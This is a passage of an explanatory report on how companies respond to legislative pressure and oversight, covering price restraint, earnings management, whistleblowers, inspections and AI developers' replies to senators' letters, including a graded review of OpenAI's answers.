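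The 4.2% figure was also a rather generous reading of the promise. Consumer prices had not risen more than 4% over any twelve months since July 1991. The only relevant match Ellison and Wolfram could find for 4.2% was the previous year's increase in the drug industry's prices. Many of the companies that chose 4.2% were therefore still raising prices faster than inflation.

Companies showed even less restraint in the prices that buyers actually paid. Hospitals, pharmacies and other buyers negotiate private discounts from the public list prices. In Ellison and Wolfram's data on actual prices for antibiotics, the clustering was faint. They suggest that the companies may have cared mainly about appearing to hold prices down, or may have sincerely tried to but lost control of the result across thousands of separate deals. In an earlier version, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, they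 described the effects of political pressure on price growth as small.

### Did the restraint outlast the threat?

The oil companies' price restraint seems to have depended on continued attention. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, studied other oil products, including diesel, and again found that large, visible companies held prices down when news coverage was extensive. They did so less when the government was busy with other issues, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them an outside reason to charge more. If their restraint did depend on attention, lawmakers would have had to keep up the pressure to maintain it.

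Credit card rates, by contrast, stayed low long after April 1992, when newspapers stopped treating a cap as a serious possibility. Stango suspects that the threat never fully went away. When a rumour spread during the Clinton administration that the president was reconsidering a cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11% in a day, then recovered when the White House denied it. But AT&T and other large companies from outside banking had also begun to issue cards and compete hard on price, and better credit scoring let issuers offer different rates to different customers. Stango accepts that these changes may explain the later fall in rates better than the threat does. It is therefore much less clear that pressure from Congress kept rates low after the first year or so.

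In the drug case, Clinton's plan collapsed in September 1994, but Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies then raised prices faster to catch up. Later increases therefore started from a lower price, so customers kept the benefit of the slowdown even if the promise lapsed. The trade association had offered its enforcement scheme only as a temporary measure and had not said what would happen to it if the reform failed.

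### Changing the accounts or the advertising

A company can also make a law less likely by changing what lawmakers and voters think of the company. High profits attract accusations of overcharging, so managers under scrutiny have a reason to report lower profits. Key (1997), in *Political cost incentives for earnings management in the cable television industry*, studied cable companies, whose managers had a strong motive to do this. Congress had freed most cable companies from price controls in 1984. By 1990, subscribers were complaining about rising bills, and supporters of new controls were accusing the companies of making monopoly profits.

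The method looks for signs of accounting choices that lower reported profit. Reported profit differs from cash flow because of accruals, which are accounting entries, such as depreciation, that change profit without moving any cash. Managers have some discretion over them. The article builds on Key's dissertation, *The Theory of Political Costs and the Cable Television Industry*, written under her earlier name (Galligan 1995). In it, she used four earlier years to estimate a company's normal accruals from its equipment, intangible assets and number of subscribers, and treated the rest as discretionary.

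During the two years of congressional scrutiny, discretionary accruals lowered the reported profits of 23 cable companies by an average of about 1% of their assets a year. For companies that only did cable, which had the most to lose, the figure was 2.4% in the first year and 2.9% in the second. The average for the whole group was not quite statistically significant, and it shrank when Galligan included deferred taxes. The result for cable-only companies held after that change, at 1.7% and 2.2%. The study measured accounts but not prices, so it does not show whether companies also changed what they charged. Congress restored controls on cable prices anyway in October 1992, in its only successful override of a veto by President Bush.

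The pattern extends beyond cable companies. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* reports that companies lowered their discretionary accruals while the government was investigating them for antitrust violations, and that a matched group of companies not under investigation showed no such change.

More recent research examines what companies tell the public. In *Political costs and strategic corporate communication*, Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2026) found that industries whose members had testified repeatedly before Congress increased their advertising everywhere, but the increase was 132% larger in the areas represented by the politicians who oversaw the hearings. A more detailed 2022 working paper by Cuny and colleagues covers 450 appearances by 213 corporations between 2015 and 2019, and counts an industry as under scrutiny only if its members testified at least three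 times in a year. The extra advertising was greater in election years and after longer or more hostile hearings. The paper's main example is Facebook, which ran a campaign promising to "do more to keep you safe" in 2018, the year its chief executive testified about privacy.

Cuny and colleagues still found the effect after removing the areas where companies were most likely to be advertising simply because their own customers and staff were nearby. This check mattered because politicians often join committees that matter to local employers. Cuny and colleagues did not test whether the advertising made a law less likely, because they could not separate its influence from that of the underlying problem.

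In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang found a similar preference for inexpensive signals. When a senator became chair of a committee concerned with corporate social responsibility, companies in the senator's state issued more press releases about their good works. Most of the increase came from releases about less costly activities.

Companies can also respond to political pressure by making political donations instead of changing their conduct. Ellison and Wolfram found that drug companies with longer-lasting patents, which had more future profit at stake, increased their political contributions more in 1993. The correlation was 0.80, though it fell to 0.39 when they only compared companies above the median with those below it. These companies were no more likely than others to limit their price rises to 4.2%. A company that wants to make a law less likely will presumably choose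 the cheapest way to do so, which may not be conceding what lawmakers asked for.

A hearing may not harm the company that testifies. Feinstein suggested that embarrassment might explain why agencies improve after a hearing, and if a public company is embarrassed, its share price should fall. Studies of share prices conflict. University of Arkansas' *Companies Benefit From Giving Congressional Testimony, Study Finds* describes research on Fortune 500 companies that testified between 2004 and 2014, whose shares rose on average. According to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony*, a summary of the same research, hostile questioning helped high-status witnesses, perhaps because investors looked more closely and were reassured. But *A source of new information*, a thesis on 99 companies that testified at 117 hearings between 2000 and 2005, found that their shares fell,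 and that politically sensitive companies lost most. The samples differ in both years and types of company, so each result may be right for its own sample. Lawmakers cannot assume that an AI company's share price will fall if a hearing goes badly for it.

### Which concessions to expect from AI developers

A company would pay at most *p* × *L* to remove the threat of a law entirely. In the invented example, that is 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million. Suppose that holding back a profitable model for three months of extra safety testing would cost $500 million. Avoiding the law could justify that delay only if the company put the chance of the law at 25% or more. A $5 million change would be worth making if it cut that chance by just over a quarter of a percentage point. Pressure from lawmakers should therefore bring cheap concessions fairly easily, but expensive ones only when a law is a real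 prospect.

We should also expect companies to choose visible concessions, because lawmakers can only respond to a change they know about. A concession that would be worth $80 million to a company if lawmakers were certain to learn of it is worth $20 million if the chance is one in four. Changes to AI chatbots for minors are a likely choice, since parents and journalists can check the product themselves. Better protection of a model's weights, the files that contain the trained system, would attract little notice even if it did more for safety.

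Companies also have reason to prefer concessions they can reverse. If a safeguard costs $10 million a month and the company can drop it once Congress loses interest, a benefit of $80 million pays for eight months. Only a much larger benefit would justify a permanent commitment. Lawmakers who understand this should give less credit for promises that a company can easily withdraw, and a developer that wants the credit would then have to make its promises harder to withdraw.

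An oversight letter may not create much pressure of this kind. The credit card companies had just seen 74 senators vote for a cap, and the drug companies were facing a new president's main domestic policy. A letter from a few members, especially in the minority, probably changes the odds of a law very little. It can still help if it names a specific change and the signatories have enough influence to make a bill depend on whether the company makes that change. A letter that expresses only general concern doesn't identify anything the company could do to avoid a bill.

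Safety practices are also harder to observe than prices, which complicates applying the price studies to AI. Anyone could look up a bank's interest rate the month after the Senate vote, but outsiders mostly cannot see how long a developer tested a model, whether it fixed what the tests found, or how it treated employees who objected to a release. They can read its published safety framework, which is in some ways like a drug's list price because it is public and the company writes it knowing that politicians may be looking. The company's conduct when the framework would delay a launch is more like the discounted price, where the drug companies' restraint was hardest to find.

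Ellison and Wolfram could check the real prices because a market research firm had collected them from both manufacturers and buyers. With AI safety, buyers usually don't have a second copy of the company's records. Former employees may know part of what the records contain, and a subpoena can sometimes obtain more, as the Senate's subpoena to the classified-advertising site Backpage did.

Skipping a price increase also has a longer-lasting effect than taking a safety precaution. If a drug company skips one increase, its customers pay less for years, even if it never shows restraint again. But a developer that tests one model with unusual care under pressure from Congress can test the next one less carefully. Evidence that prices stayed down after a threat had passed is therefore a poor guide to whether safety practices would last.

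The secrecy weakens the incentive even for a developer willing to make an expensive change. If lawmakers cannot tell real precautions from a well-written policy, the precautions cost more than the policy but do no more to reduce the chance of a law. The drug makers' trade association wanted independent audits partly to stop its own members from cheating. Audits could also let an AI developer prove that it had made a concession outsiders cannot see.

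The model also helps distinguish political pressure from a developer's other reasons for taking precautions. A company that adopts a costly safeguard without telling anyone is probably not responding to Congress, but it may well be if it announces the safeguard just before a hearing.

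## Do complaints and whistleblowers bring the most serious problems to light?

Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody complaining, and most people who could complain never do. Research on wages, workplace safety and corporate fraud shows that complaints and whistleblowers expose some very serious wrongdoing that official watchdogs miss. But whether people complain depends heavily on what they can see, what they stand to lose and who will help them. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to where the worst problems are.

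### Four steps from a problem to a response

Before an alarm can achieve anything, someone has to see the problem, recognise it as a problem, be willing to report it, and reach a body that acts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the problem leads to action is then:

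*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%*

None of the steps looks hopeless, yet 39 out of 40 such problems lead to nothing.

Because the probabilities multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the chance of action. Willingness to report has the most room to improve. If everyone who recognised the problem reported it, the chance of action would rise to 12.5%, whereas perfecting any other step would raise it only to 5%. This favours protecting or paying whistleblowers, unless another step is much easier to improve. If few people understand a problem, recognition may be the weakest step, and paying whistleblowers would then achieve little.

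The number of witnesses matters too. In the example, any one employee has a 5% chance of seeing, recognising and reporting the problem. If ten employees decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%, and the chance that action follows is about 20%. But colleagues often fear the same manager, so their decisions are not independent. A company can also limit a sensitive project to a few people.

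A low chance of action also weakens deterrence. In *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil (2010) applied the standard theory to the Wage and Hour Division, the US agency that enforces minimum wage and overtime law. To deter a violation, the penalty has to equal the employer's gain divided by the probability of an investigation. If an employer gains $1,000 by underpaying workers, the penalty has to be $10,000 when that probability is 10% and $40,000 when it is 2.5%.

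### Complaints and actual violations

Workers' complaints prompted 76% of the Wage and Hour Division's investigations in 2008, so it matters whether complaints come from the industries with the most violations. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* examined both wage and safety law and found that actual compliance explained relatively little of the variation in complaints. Weil cites a conservative estimate, from his work with Amanda Pyles, of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, though the ratio varies widely between industries.

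Weil compares industries' complaint rates with their violation rates. Complaints guide inspectors well where both rates are high or both are low. Inspectors spend too much time on industries where workers complain a lot about relatively few violations. The more serious error is spending too little time on industries where violations are common but workers stay silent because of their immigration status, fear for their jobs or ignorance of their rights. When a complaint does come from such an industry, Weil recommends investigating it more thoroughly and inspecting other workplaces there too. Lawmakers could treat a rare complaint from a secretive company the same way.

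Survey evidence shows that few complaints about workplace violations reach the government. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food service workers directly instead of relying on inspection records. They found that 38% had experienced a violation. Of these workers, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and only 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues link the low reporting rate to fear of retaliation. The Regulatory Review reports that more than 22% of American workers say this fear would stop them from reporting unsafe conditions.

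Complaints to the government were eight times as common among unionised workers as among other workers. Unions may give workers the protection and advice they need, but workers who join unions may also be readier to complain than others. In the survey, managers also heard far more complaints than agencies did, so a legislative committee could ask a company for the complaints its staff have made instead of waiting for an employee to come forward.

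### Inspections and publicity

Random inspection is a form of police-patrol oversight. California's safety regulator used it in hazardous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

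Random selection for inspection matters because inspectors often visit after an accident. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise anyway, so a visit that achieved nothing could still appear to have worked. Levine and colleagues also used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because inspections tend to make employers keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. Hearings on improper payments had a similar effect on agencies' reported error rates.

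The experiment shows that a regulator can find and reduce serious dangers without waiting for a complaint. It does not show that patrols work better than alarms, because, as Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee, it did not examine inspections prompted by complaints or serious accidents. It also covered only single-site companies in one state, and it could not measure how the threat of inspection affected workplaces that inspectors never visited.

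Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to other companies. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties reached $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares workplaces near employers just above that threshold with workplaces near employers just below it, because the two groups of employers were otherwise similar. It estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement that followed one press release. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres.

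Lawmakers should not expect the same result from publishing an oversight letter. OSHA's inspectors had already found violations and imposed a fine, whereas a letter may contain only suspicions and questions. In slides on the same research, Johnson (2022) reported that OSHA's publicity had a much larger effect where unions were stronger, and a larger one where local newspapers were strong. He concluded that employers complied partly to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

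### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Large frauds are a harder test of alarms than unpaid overtime, because the people responsible try to hide them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. For instance, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

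| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Analysts exposed most of the remaining cases that Dyck and colleagues attribute to a particular group. Weighting cases by the size of fines and settlements raises journalists' share to 24%. This suggests the press is especially useful in the largest scandals, where a story can advance a reporter's career. Official watchdogs can also improve. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. These figures don't measure how many frauds were never exposed.

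Employees who speak up risk serious harm to their careers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Congress added legal protection for corporate whistleblowers in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it made employees more likely to expose fraud.

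Paying whistleblowers seems to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are more common in healthcare, because the government pays for much of it in America. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, a difference that remained after controlling for other features of the industries. Successful claimants in their sample received an average of $46.7 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) also found that rewards did not increase the number of frivolous suits.

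The comparison between industries shows who exposes fraud but not whether rewards deter it. Rewards should deter fraud if they make exposure more likely and penalties stay the same, but a high share of cases exposed by employees is not evidence that companies commit fewer frauds.

The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered for a violation. Someone who reveals a dangerous but legal practice would receive nothing, which limits the Act's usefulness as a model for AI legislation.

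### When a biased alarm is still informative

Many people who raise alarms have something to gain. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call people who report on a politician to voters "sentinels" and model what voters can learn from three types. A neutral sentinel reports whatever it knows, an electoral challenger reports only what damages the politician, and an activist or trade group wants a particular policy, whoever holds office. The model is about elections, but a company's commercial rival is much like the challenger, and a group that wants a product banned is like the activist.

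If voters cannot check a claim, they learn something only from a neutral sentinel, because biased ones would make the same accusation whatever the facts. Bias matters much less when there are documents or other evidence that voters can easily check. Voters can then learn from silence too, since it is mildly reassuring when a critic who is always looking for faults has had a good chance to find one and reports nothing. When a challenger publishes all the bad news and the politician publishes all the good news, voters get as much evidence as a neutral sentinel would have given them.

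Accurate alarms can still distort behaviour, because people may avoid the choice that is easiest to expose instead of the worst one. Suppose an official is 60% sure that a new policy is right. Voters have a 50% chance of finding out if adopting it is a mistake, but only a 10% chance if keeping the old policy is a mistake. Adopting the new policy therefore carries a 20% risk of embarrassment (0.4 × 0.5), compared with 6% for keeping the old one (0.6 × 0.1). An official who cares mainly about reputation will keep the old policy, although it is probably the wrong choice.

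Cameron and Gordon suggest that this helps explain American criminal justice policy. For decades, crimes by released prisoners made dramatic news and the social costs of imprisonment did not, so politicians had a reason to favour harsh sentences. Phone cameras later made police violence much easier to expose, which changed politicians' incentives. Companies have a similar incentive to fix first the faults that are most likely to be exposed.

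### Which legislators respond?

Legislators also need the time and knowledge to pursue an alarm. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler studied the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee during a dispute over stricter federal limits on smog and soot, which President Clinton approved in June 1997. They counted the arguments each member made for or against the limits in letters and at five hearings. In interviews, they asked 15 lobbyists how often they had contacted each member's office.

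Lobbyists on both sides concentrated on members who already agreed with them. They explained research, assembled data and drafted hearing questions, which made it easier for those members to act. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical supporter of the limits would make about one argument with no contact from health and environmental groups, and almost four after 30 contacts. For opponents, 30 contacts with industry lobbyists raised the estimate from 2.5 to about four. Campaign donations had no clear effect.

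Lobbyists may have contacted members they expected to be active anyway. Hall and Miler's tests found no sign of this, but a study of 51 legislators in one prominent dispute is too limited to rule it out. If lobbying did increase members' activity, an alarm gets more attention when an organised group can do some of the work for legislators. Industry had the advantage in this case, with about twice as many contacts as its opponents. A lone employee with an equally serious complaint could give legislators much less help.

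### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen had documents, expertise and organised help. As a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, she could read the company's internal research and understand it. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages, which she later shared with the *Wall Street Journal*, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, represented her.

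An oversight letter had just failed to obtain some of the same information. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for its research on young people's mental health. The company sent six pages that did not include its own studies. In September the *Journal* published findings from them, including one from an internal slide that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The disclosure shifted the argument from whether the research existed to what it meant. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such concerns, and it released two of the research presentations with its own comments.

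The company's conduct changed less. On 27 September it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13, eight days before Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee. The timing suggests that the disclosures mattered, but 44 attorneys general had already asked Facebook in May to drop the project. Instagram introduced optional reminders to take a break on 7 December, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the same subcommittee. Both changes were visible and easy to reverse, as the economics of legislative threats would predict. Facebook also restricted access to some of its internal discussions about safety, which made it harder for another employee to do what Haugen had done.

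Instagram made a larger change in September 2024, when it began placing teenagers in accounts with stricter default settings. By then, dozens of states had sued its parent company, now called Meta, and several governments had passed or proposed new rules. Haugen's disclosures contributed to that pressure, but no one can say how much of the change they caused.

Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, as part of a larger bill, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, more than three and a half years after Haugen's testimony. Haugen's disclosures, backed by strong evidence and supported by both parties, had quickly produced information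 and some changes in conduct, but by then had not led to the law their main supporters in the Senate wanted.

### The harms that alarms miss

Haugen could reveal research on harm that millions of users might already have experienced. Fire-alarm oversight is much less likely to work for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. If a system has a 1% chance each year of failing disastrously, it has a 95% chance of running for five years without a disaster. During that time its users will have nothing to complain about, and its managers may take the good record as evidence that it is safe.

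Harm that appears years after the decision that caused it may go unreported, because victims may not connect the two and the employees who knew about the decision may have left. Technical harms can be missed even when they happen in the open, because most witnesses do not understand what they are seeing. A worker can usually tell that a wage payment is missing, but it takes expertise to recognise that a safety test was too easy.

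Some dangers are visible only inside the company, so reporting them depends on a few employees whom managers could easily identify. Evidence from corporate fraud is somewhat reassuring. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were more likely to expose a fraud, but that this advantage disappeared in an analysis that gave more weight to the largest cases. They concluded that the effort of finding information is less of a barrier when the stakes are high. But large frauds often leave traces in public accounts and share prices, so the finding may not extend to problems such as an untested safeguard, which may leave no public trace.

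A danger may be rare, technical and hidden. If employees have a 0.1 chance of seeing it and a 0.2 chance of then recognising it, and the last two steps are unchanged, the probability of action falls from 2.5% to 0.2%. Even if every employee who recognised the danger reported it, the probability would be only 1%. Routine inspections could raise it further by putting people with the right expertise where they can see the problem. Inspectors can also miss rare failures, especially if they examine only a small sample, but they can look for them before anyone has been harmed.

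## What do AI companies say when lawmakers write to them?

AI companies usually answer lawmakers' letters, often quickly, but their answers contain few facts that were not already public. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to 24 technology companies about AI and elections in 2024, 20 replied. That summer, five senators asked OpenAI twelve questions about safety, and the company gave a new, checkable fact in answer to only one.

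### Grading a reply

To grade a reply, take each numbered question separately and give the answer one of four grades:

- New fact: the answer gives a specific fact that bears on the question, was not already public and could in principle be checked.
- Already public: the answer bears on the question but repeats what the company or the press had already published.
- General assurance: the company states an intention, or says that it follows good practice, without details that anyone could check.
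- No answer: the company passes over the question or answers an easier one.

An answer with several parts gets the grade of its best part, which favours the company. The grades measure what lawmakers learned, not whether the company behaved well, so a frank "yes, as we announced in May" is graded as already public. A low grade can also be the lawmakers' fault, if they asked a question the company could answer truthfully without revealing anything.

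### Twelve questions for OpenAI

On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz, three other Democratic senators and an independent wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Newspapers had recently reported that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model and made departing staff sign restrictive agreements. The letter, which Schatz's office (2024) published, set a deadline of 13 August. Although the senators were not writing for a committee, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early.

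| Question, abridged | Kwon's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20% of computing resources for safety research, and how? | It still upholds the promise, which covers safety work across the company | General assurance |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless the agreement is mutual | Already public |
| 3. Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to bar them from selling shares? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity | No answer |
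| 4. How can employees raise concerns about safety and security, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | Through an "integrity line"; nothing on whether anyone had | Already public |
| 5. How does it stop criminals and foreign states from stealing its models? | It cited a retired general on its board, research grants and the closing of hostile users' accounts | Already public |
| 6. Does it follow the whistleblower rules that it sets for its suppliers? | It cited its staff handbook and the integrity line | General assurance |
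| 7. Do independent experts test its systems before release? | More than 100 external experts helped to assess GPT-4o | New fact |
| 8. Will independent experts have a role in its testing and governance? | A new safety and security committee is reviewing its processes | Already public |
| 9. Will it commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model to test before release? | It is working with the US AI Safety Institute | General assurance |
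| 10. How does it monitor released models, what misuse has it found, and how big must a problem be before it notices? | It has closed the accounts of some hostile operations | Already public |
| 11. Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | Nothing | No answer |
| 12. Can it document how it will meet its voluntary commitments to the White House? | It restated the commitments | General assurance |

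OpenAI therefore gave one new fact, repeated public material five times, offered four general assurances and left two questions unanswered. Some of these grades are debatable. A stricter grader would mark question 5 as unanswered, because having a general on the board does not explain how OpenAI protects a model's files. The same grader might object to the grade for question 8, since the committee's leaders, according to VentureBeat, were Altman and three other members of OpenAI's board. A more generous grader could count the exception for mutual agreements as new, although OpenAI had told former employees about it in May. Even then, OpenAI would have given two new facts in response to twelve questions.

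Kwon's reply gave the senators one minor new fact, which was that more than 100 outside experts had tested GPT-4o (Press Herald, 2024). OpenAI had put the number at more than 70 when it launched the model in May, and it published the new figure itself eight days after the reply, in its 8 August safety report on the model. The higher number did little to settle the worry behind the senators' question, because it does not show whether the testers had enough time. An OpenAI representative had told the *Washington Post* that the company "squeezed" its safety testing into a week.

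### Did OpenAI ignore the important questions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, complained that OpenAI had ignored all the important questions. He cared most about question 3, the second half of question 4, question 9 and possibly question 6.

He was right about two of them. In question 3, the senators had tried to prevent an evasion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depend on sales that the company arranges. A critic who keeps her shares but cannot join these sales may be unable to sell them. Kwon answered that OpenAI did not cancel shares, which was not what the senators had asked. He also did not answer a yes-or-no question about whether employees had complained about cybersecurity.

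The charge is only partly right on question 9. Kwon did not make the commitment, but the next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next foundation model. OpenAI and the institute announced an agreement on 29 August. OpenAI's entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* has since reported work with both the American and British institutes. The senators may have hastened the announcement, but Altman's wording implies the talks were already under way.

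Kwon gave an answer of sorts to question 6, but outsiders had not seen the handbook and so could not check it. He directly answered whether former employees may criticise the company, which is surely an important question. But he was most direct where OpenAI had already changed its policy under pressure from the press and its own staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff had asked for the employment agreements in July and still did not have them when Kwon replied.

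An evasive answer does not prove that the truth is damaging. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that OpenAI would exclude its critics from share sales, because that would look terrible. He was puzzled that the company had not ruled it out.

### What became of the 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models). In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to that share and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

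Nobody had settled how to measure the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the rest in the final year. The senators cited Kahn's article in a footnote, but they asked whether OpenAI would honour a commitment of 20% "of its computing resources". They left out the words that limited it to 20% of what the company had in July 2023.

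That omission matters because AI companies' computing power grows fast. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units three years later. It could then keep the promise in full by setting aside 20 units, or 2% of its compute. A senator who heard that OpenAI was upholding its 20% commitment could easily assume this meant 20% of its current compute, which in this example would be ten times as much.

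Kwon also described the purpose of the promise more broadly than OpenAI had in 2023, writing that it had always covered safety efforts across the company and not just one team. The original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, partly supports him. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. "AI safety" is a much wider category, and a company could use it to include routine work on making its current products work as intended.

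Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That contradicts what most people took the promise to mean, but it does not quite show that OpenAI broke the promise as Kwon described it, because other teams' work would count and the four years run until July 2027. The senators could have prevented much of this confusion by asking how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and how much of it each safety project had used each quarter since.

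OpenAI answered the senators' last question more fully in February 2025, when it published an account of its voluntary commitments before an AI summit in Paris (OpenAI, 2025). The company named the outside groups METR and Apollo Research as partners in its risk assessments and said it had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. This was more specific than Kwon's reply, but it came six months after the senators' deadline, and the summit could explain the timing.

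### Twenty replies about elections

Warner's inquiry was broader than Schatz's. In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May to ask what they were doing about it. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted replies from 19 of the 24 companies. A release from Warner's office, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), lists replies from 20, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and names Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota as the four that did not respond.

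A reply rate of 83% is high for a letter that the companies didn't have to answer. They had made the promise only three months earlier, and most had some progress to report. Makanju (2024), replying for OpenAI about two weeks after Warner wrote, began with the company's work on content provenance (ways of documenting where an image or recording came from), a subject companies are glad to be asked about.

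Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement". Many of them had clear policies against misuse and had tested their models before release, but he saw "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He found that few gave people a clear way to report that someone had used AI to impersonate them, or to get the material removed, and he saw little sign of sustained work with local journalists and election officials.

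These gaps are probably the most useful thing Warner learned. One company might have forgotten to mention a reporting channel, but when most of 20 companies fail to describe one, it is reasonable to suspect that few have a good one. Warner could draw this conclusion because he wrote to a whole group about the same promise and published the answers side by side.

Publishing the replies also let others use them. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research and advocacy institute at New York University, drew on them to check whether the companies had kept their promises. It also wrote to the companies for progress statements. Some sent nothing, so it graded them on what they had already told Warner or the public. A reply with little news can still be useful later because it records what a company said it was doing at the time.

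There is less evidence that the letters changed what the companies did. Senator Warner wrote to AI companies again before the 2026 elections, urging them to take specific steps. His office described the letter as a follow-up to his earlier requests.

### Harder and easier questions in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2025 Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health and education committee, and Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about teenagers who had killed themselves after using AI chatbots. The letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2025) asked six questions, five of which can be answered with yes or no, and set a deadline of 15 October. One question was whether OpenAI had "internal procedures in place to identify and track adverse events". Any large company can truthfully answer yes to that, and the senators did not ask how many such events OpenAI had recorded.

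OpenAI could measure something close to that. On 27 October it published an estimate that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate is far more informative than a description of procedures, and lawmakers could have asked for such a figure directly.

Elizabeth Warren's letter of 28 January 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026) was much more exacting, and a complete answer would consist almost entirely of new facts. She wanted to know whether OpenAI might one day need a government bailout. She asked for its projected revenue for every year from 2025 to 2032 and whether any ChatGPT subscription was profitable on 1 January 2026. She also asked for the dates, participants and contents of its talks with the government about loan guarantees.

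In both letters, the questions were poorly matched to the sender's power to compel answers. Cassidy's committee could follow up with a subpoena, but he asked questions that a company could answer from its website. Warren, who belonged to the minority party, asked for figures that a private company guards closely.

Neither lawmakers nor companies have to publish the answers to such letters. Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office did publish a reply of 20 December 2024, in which Park (2024), writing for OpenAI, answered her and Senator Rick Scott about sexual images made without consent. But senators often announce their questions to the press and do not publish the answers. The public then cannot tell whether a company replied fully, or at all, and the company gains no credit with voters for being candid. In another letter to Altman about chatbots, which Capitol Releases reproduced, Schatz and three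 colleagues from both parties asked for "improved public self-reporting", which would avoid this problem.

### British lawmakers and Google's missing safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they test their models and about any government involvement in the testing. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, a Google manager explained the missing report to journalists in April by saying that the release was "experimental". Google published a six-page summary about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

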